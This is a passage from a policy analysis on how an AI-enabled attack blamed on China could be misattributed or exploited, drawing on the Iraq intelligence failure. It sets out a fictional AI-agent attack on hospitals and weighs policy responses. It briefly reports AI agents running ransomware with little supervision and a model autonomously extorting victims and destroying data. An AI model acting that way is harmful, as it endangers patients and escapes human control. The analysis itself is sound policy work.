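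Even a correct warning would not be enough to justify a strike. The president would also need to know that bombing would stop the programme, which it might not do if the developers had copied the model to other sites. He or she would need good reason to think that China's lead would last and be dangerous. Stokes writes that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the military gains from being first are easy to overstate, since opponents adapt and AGI would meet many of the same obstacles that make decisive victories rare. Players in the "Two Moonshots" scenario, another exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. Their views on whether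 it would last affected how seriously they considered options that could make a crisis less stable.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centres over how China might use them in future. He was thinking of the risk of war between two nuclear powers. The attackers might also never find out whether they had been right. American investigators could search Iraq after the invasion and established within two years that the weapons did not exist. Bombs would destroy much of the evidence in a Chinese data centre, and Beijing would be very unlikely to let Americans examine the rest.

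Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage would be enough to deter a rival. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect great powers to attack a rival's data centres, or their electricity supply, before it can build an AI that surpasses humans in every important field. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks their argument into three claims and examines the grounds for each. Such a threat deters only if a government that holds back can show that it has done so. Iraq had destroyed its weapons but could not prove it. China could open some data centres to inspectors, but that would expose its companies' secrets, and Washington could still suspect that China had other data centres.

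Frelinger and Mueller of RAND propose a strategy that depends less on good intelligence. They would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and build defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. These measures would be worthwhile whether China was one year from AGI or twenty. They would do little to reassure someone convinced that whoever gets AGI first will be unstoppable, but that person would need far better evidence than anyone now has to justify starting a war over it.

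### Who would judge the evidence

In a crisis, a few companies would hold much of the evidence at first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the records of how people use their models and the engineers who can interpret those records. They also sell to the government and lobby it, and in July 2026 one of them turned out to be the source of the attack. Their findings may still be accurate, as OpenAI's admission against its own interest suggests. But an accusation against China that also helps the accuser's business should be checked more closely against the raw records.

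The intelligence agencies are the obvious choice to carry out that examination. They can compare a company's records with intercepts and spies' reports, and rules adopted after the Iraq failure require them to describe their sources and to separate likelihood from confidence. But they may need the companies' expertise, and their analysts increasingly use AI tools. If an agency checked a company's claim with a chatbot that had read the company's report, the agency would still have only one source.

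On 4 October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, who heads those agencies as director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the secretaries of defense and the treasury, and David Sacks among its members. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for, so its report is due around 1 February 2027.

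Trump said the force would coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and would protect Americans' interests. According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, and it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Days before the announcement, Trump hosted AI company heads and said they had signed a voluntary agreement under which the industry would largely police itself.

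That mandate does not put the force in charge of attributing attacks or assessing China's progress. Clayton's presence could be useful, since someone who sees the secret intelligence can correct colleagues who overstate it. But as director of national intelligence, Clayton is supposed to tell the president what the agencies believe, even when it is unwelcome. Clayton now also leads a group whose stated aim is to keep America ahead, alongside officials who have spent years arguing about how to do so. In 2002 Condoleezza Rice and Lewis Libby received the intelligence on Iraq and also helped plan how the White House would present it. If an AI attack came this winter and the evidence against China was thin, Clayton would have to tell the president so while also leading a group working on how to beat China.

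## How an AI crisis blamed on a rival could be redirected

Officials have never blamed China for an AI disaster in the United States, so any account of how Washington would respond is conjecture. But readers can compare each step of a hypothetical case with past events.

### A hypothetical attack on hospitals

This scenario is fictional. One morning, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) encrypt patient records and shut down laboratory systems at 300 American hospitals. Surgeons cancel operations, ambulances drive farther, and about 40 patients die in the first week because treatment comes too late. Investigators recover the model behind the agents and find it is a modified copy of a Chinese company's open-weight model. Three weeks later, officials announce with "moderate confidence" that Chinese intelligence officers directed the attack.

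A large cyberattack is no longer good evidence that a government is behind it. *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026) describes an extortion attack that a language model ran by itself. The model lost the data it had encrypted, so a criminal who only wanted a ransom could do permanent damage to a hospital. *BOSSAI*, from the security company Acronis, describes a single operator who used 12 AI agents to attack organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

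The closest precedent for the attribution is a case that Amazon disclosed in November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Amazon*, reports that hackers linked to China had used AI agents to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in medical imaging software. The targets were universities in East Asia, not hospitals, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026). The hackers had left their control system open to the internet, so Amazon could read their instructions and the agents' output, but it still blamed an unidentified China-linked group with only moderate confidence, citing the language of the instructions and a time zone. Investigators of the hospital attack would probably have less evidence.

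It would still be reasonable to suspect Beijing. Hackers affiliated with the Chinese state have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI, according to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). But the use of a Chinese model would be weak evidence that the attacker was Chinese. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. It spread using a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, and seven months later the American government blamed North Korea.

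### The first day, month and year

On the first day, officials would know which hospitals were down and perhaps which model the attackers had used, but not who was running it. Players in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise started from a similar position, with 26 people dead in Los Angeles and no known culprit. Fifty people, about a third of them current or former officials, took part over four sessions in 2025. Those who blamed China saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. They leaned towards more aggressive action because they were unsure whether more attacks would follow.

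The players also listed steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In the hospital case, officials could take such steps within hours without accusing anyone.

The first chance to redirect the crisis would come from how people described it. "Chinese AI has shut down American hospitals" would be accurate about the model, but most listeners would hear an accusation against the Chinese government. CNAS (2026) distinguishes the Chinese state's use of AI as a weapon from the risks created by the global spread of Chinese models, which exist "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Bush's speeches blurred a similar distinction by mentioning the hijackers and Saddam Hussein in the same sentence.

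Over the first month, advocates would put forward proposals they already had. Supporters of chip controls could argue that the model's makers had trained it on American chips. Companies that build data centres could argue that America needed cheaper models of its own, and defence contractors could call for AI that can counterattack. Supporters of licensing, under which a developer needs government approval before releasing a powerful model, could argue that this model should never have been released. Congressional leaders might combine these proposals in one bill with emergency money for hospitals. A member who doubted the section on data centres would then have to explain voting against money for hospitals, much as Democrats in 2002 had to explain why they would leave Saddam in power.

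"Moderate confidence" would probably not survive the month either. In speeches it would easily become "China attacked us".

Suppose ten months later a hosting company's records show that a criminal gang in a third country had rented the servers. Officials could withdraw the accusation, but developers would already be building under the new permits and the Pentagon would have signed its contracts. The package would probably stay in place unless Congress had given someone the job of reconsidering it. If the records instead confirmed that Beijing had ordered the attack, the United States would have good grounds for sanctions or another penalty, but the permits would still have nothing to do with hospitals.

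### Three tests for a proposed response

Three questions would help separate a remedy from an old proposal with a new justification. Would the proposed measure have prevented this event or limited the harm? Does the case for it depend on whom officials blame? Was the same proposal made before the event?

The first question matters most. Answering the second shows how much of the case would remain if the attribution were wrong. A yes to the third is only a reason to examine the first more closely, since people often propose sensible precautions years before anyone adopts them.

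| Proposal | Prevents or limits this attack? | Depends on whom officials blame? | Existed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls | No, but might slow later models | Only as a punishment | Yes |
| Faster data-centre construction | No | No | Yes |
| Military AI for retaliation | No, though it might deter another | Yes | Yes |
| AI tools for cyber defence | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Licensing of American models | No | No | Yes |
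| Safety tests before release in both countries | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Backups and stronger hospital networks | Yes | No | Yes |

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, makes the best case for chip controls in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026). He argues that the best open-weight models come from China, so anyone worried about such models should start by constraining Chinese AI. This argument applies whether or not Beijing ordered the attack, because a dangerous model is a threat whoever uses it. But new controls could not recall the model that attacked the hospitals, since nobody can switch off a downloaded model, as McGuire's host, Sebastian Mallaby, points out. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI cut off hackers who were using their services in an attack in Mexico. Chip controls therefore wouldn't work as a response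 to this attack, though they might help prevent a later one. The case for them would be stronger if the investigation found that the model's makers had used a particular loophole, such as renting servers abroad, and Congress closed it.

Faster data-centre construction would most clearly have failed to prevent the attack, because more American computing power would not have kept intruders out of a hospital network. An attacker will also use whichever model works. Faster construction may be good policy for other reasons, but its supporters should have to argue for it on those grounds.

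Military AI includes programs that find and repair software flaws, which could have limited the damage and are useful against any attacker. It also includes weapons for retaliation. These might deter a government, but only once someone knows which government to deter, and they would do little against a gang that nobody can find.

Supporters of licensing might be slow to admit that an American licence would not bind a company in Hangzhou or Beijing. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that Washington already restricts American models more than Chinese ones, since it exempts Chinese open-weight models from its reviews. Ending the exemption might give hospitals some warning of what a model could do, but an attacker abroad could still download it. Tests before release might have prevented this attack, but only if China had required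 them too.

There is a reasonable argument for acting before such a model exists. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists the release of catastrophically dangerous models among the events that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He recommends taking relatively cheap measures now to keep that option open. By this reasoning, governments should adopt rules on open-weight models before the hospital attack, because rules adopted afterwards could do little about the model already released.

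Safety advocates plan for policy windows as well. They call a limited disaster that might change people's minds a "warning shot". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks how a warning shot can "translate into useful changes" and how researchers might stage controlled demonstrations that would convince decision-makers. Such planning is ordinary politics, and some of it is prudent, since a plan written in advance is usually better than one written in a panic. But a 2024 safety bill revived as the answer to a Chinese open-weight model would deserve the same questions as a revived 2022 chip bill.

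Opponents of regulation could also use the attack to argue that America must drop its safety rules to stay ahead of a country that attacks hospitals. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that such rules affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they help or hurt. Abiri goes further and calls the choice between security and regulation false. That is too sweeping, because a slow or badly designed rule can delay useful defences, but fewer rules for American developers would not have stopped the attack.

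The best proposal is old and has little to do with AI. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed requiring health organisations to encrypt patient data, divide up their networks and be able to restore essential systems within 72 hours. It estimated that this would cost about $9 billion in the first year, and cost is a serious objection for a small rural hospital. But these measures would have limited the harm whether the attacker was a spy, a criminal or a runaway program. RAND (2026) makes a broader case for such spending, arguing that if damaging AI incidents become a persistent problem, a country's gains from AI will depend partly on how much it loses to them.

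### Whether such a disaster would speed up the race

People who worry about AI have long hoped that a limited disaster would persuade governments to slow down. In an online discussion about AI risk, one writer replied that the effect would depend on who or what had killed whom. An American model that caused a catastrophe by accident might turn people against the AI race, while a Chinese model that killed people in Taiwan to help China seize the island might accelerate it. Others guessed how many deaths would stop AI development, and one suggested 100,000. Another answered that about 3,000 deaths in 2001 had led to two invasions, while Covid killed more than a million Americans and led to little serious investment in preventing the next pandemic. These are only opinions, but the last comparison gives good reason to doubt that governments respond in proportion to the number of deaths.

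*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports the pessimists with a mathematical model in which two rivals decide when to deploy a very powerful AI. The first to deploy takes nearly all the gains, but a catastrophe would hurt both, whichever caused it.

A simplified version conveys the idea. Let *D* be the harm from a catastrophe, *a* the chance of one if America deploys first, and *c* the chance if China does. By going first, America lowers the expected harm by

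*D* × (*c* − *a*).

If the two chances are equal, the result is zero however large *D* is. A warning shot that made everyone more afraid would then give neither side a reason to hold back. But suppose American officials put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent if they go first and 30 per cent if China does. With *D* at 100 units of harm, going first saves

100 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 20.

If a disaster persuades them that *D* is 200, going first saves 40, so greater fear would make them hurry. An attack blamed on China could also raise their estimate of *c*, which would add to the effect.

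The weak point is the assumption that one side or the other will deploy the system. If each side could check that the other had stopped, a larger *D* would be a reason for both to stop. In the model, a severe enough disaster could also slow the race if it led governments to make developers pay for the harm they cause. So a warning shot could slow the race if the two governments had already worked out how to verify a pause. Without that, a disaster blamed on China would more likely speed it up.

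American opinion does not clearly favour a race. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

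The answers change when a question mentions the downside of slowing down. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether slowing down to reduce that risk was acceptable if the country might fall behind. Many people also think the race is already close or lost. *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) reports that over a third of Americans put China ahead. A president who wanted to speed up after an attack could appeal to both fears.

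Experiments show what changes people's minds better than polls do, but none seems to have described the same AI disaster to everyone and varied only the culprit. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries chose between packages of AI rules whose features varied at random. They tended to prefer safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. In a separate question, support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and respondents' ideology made no difference. These results suggest public support for joint rules in both China and the United States, but people who answer a survey calmly may feel differently after an attack.

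A 2021 study of cyberattacks by Ryan Shandler and colleagues is closer to the hospital case. They showed about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Israel news reports of attacks on infrastructure. Only cyberattacks that killed people produced strong support for retaliation, and anger explained this better than fear did. Forty deaths in hospitals would probably produce that anger, and the public would want to direct it at someone.

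### Where the Iraq comparison fails

China has about 600 nuclear warheads and trades heavily with the United States, so no one could expect the short, cheap war that officials expected in Iraq. The comparison with Iraq is therefore less useful for predicting a military response to the hospital attack than for understanding smaller measures, such as changes to chip rules, permits and contracts. The danger of war might make these measures more attractive, because a president who could not safely strike China would still want to be seen doing something, and they carry little risk of war.

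The AI industry is also divided, as the earlier alarms about China showed. Nvidia would lobby against new chip controls, and companies that rely on cheap Chinese models would oppose a ban, whereas Saddam had no such allies. These divisions would slow any single measure, but they might also encourage leaders to put together a larger package with something for each company. Faster permits and military contracts would be easy to offer.

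In 2002 the government held most of the secret evidence, but after an attack on hospitals much of the evidence would be in private hands. Private experts could challenge an official claim in ways the Energy Department's centrifuge specialists could not. But they would also have customers and lawsuits to think about, so their silence would not mean they agreed.

Beijing has its own reasons to fear AI agents. In September 2026 the head of China's spy agency warned that AI could endanger national security, according to AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). Programmers in California had just shown that they could use AI to build an attack that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's most important app. The Center for American Progress says a rogue AI causing chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. If the hospital attack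 was an accident or a crime, Beijing might therefore want to help find the cause, whereas Saddam had little to offer that Washington would have trusted.

That interest has limits. A Chinese scholar told AFP that China worries "security" could be used to hold back its technology. Before talks in September, China's state broadcaster called for separating "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The distinction is close to the first test, and it also suits Beijing, which would classify chip controls as competition. The Center for American Progress proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings between the two governments. If China called on the first day of a crisis, it could offer useful records or lie, and American investigators would have to check whatever it provided.

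The largest difference from the 2001 case is that China, unlike Iraq, might be responsible for the crisis it is blamed for. Chinese hackers break into American networks, and Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, warns that AI is making their attacks harder to detect and punish. Assuming that every accusation against China is false, as the claims about Iraq were, would also be a serious mistake.

### Safeguards and their costs

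Each of the following safeguards answers a particular failure over Iraq, and each would get in the way if the danger was real.

After the hospital attack, officials could **publish separate confidence levels** for which model ran the agents, who operated it, and whether a government gave the order. They might have high confidence about the model but low confidence about a government's role. In 2002, the drafters of the public white paper removed such distinctions by cutting "we judge", so their judgments read as facts. If officials did publish their doubts, Beijing would quote every one, allies might hesitate to join in sanctions, and the attacker would learn how much investigators knew.

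In the October 2002 estimate, the State Department's doubts that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa appeared only in an annex. If an estimate blames a rival for an AI crisis, any agency that rejects that conclusion should be able to say so on the first page, with its reasons. This would give officials who dislike a finding an easy way to undermine it, and the dissenters may be wrong. It also would not help if every agency made the same mistake, as they did about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons.

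After an AI attack, investigators from outside both the AI company and the White House should examine the company's raw logs. The CIA first questioned Curveball a year after the invasion of Iraq, and accepting a company's account of its records without examining them would be the equivalent. The Cyber Safety Review Board could have developed into a body that did this work, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were studying Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. Outside access takes time and puts patients' privacy and trade secrets at risk. It would also help little if the attackers had run the model on their own machines and wiped them.

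**Separate votes on separate measures.** In October 2002 a single vote both strengthened Bush's position at the United Nations and authorised the war. After the hospital attack, Congress could vote first on emergency aid and network security, then on penalties for China, and separately on chips, data centres and military contracts. The drawback is that Congress often passes measures only as part of a package. Hospital aid might get fewer votes alone than in a larger bill, and the harshest measure might be the most popular.

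**Review dates.** Nobody had the job of revising the October estimate when inspectors found no nuclear programme, and Congress did not repeal the 2002 authorisation until December 2025. A law passed after the hospital attack could expire after a year unless Congress renewed it in light of an updated assessment of who was responsible. Businesses would find it hard to plan a power station or a chip factory around such a law, and Beijing might wait for it to lapse. Congress can also remove expiry dates. It set one for 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed six weeks after the September attacks, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

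The delays would do the most harm in the first days. If the agents were still spreading, patients could die while officials waited for outside investigators. One way to reduce this harm is to let officials immediately take measures that they can reverse or that don't depend on who the culprit is, such as disconnecting infected systems, and to keep the delays for sanctions, military action and permanent laws. Some measures will be hard to classify. Officials could lift a block on a Chinese cloud company after a week, for example, but Beijing might retaliate before then.
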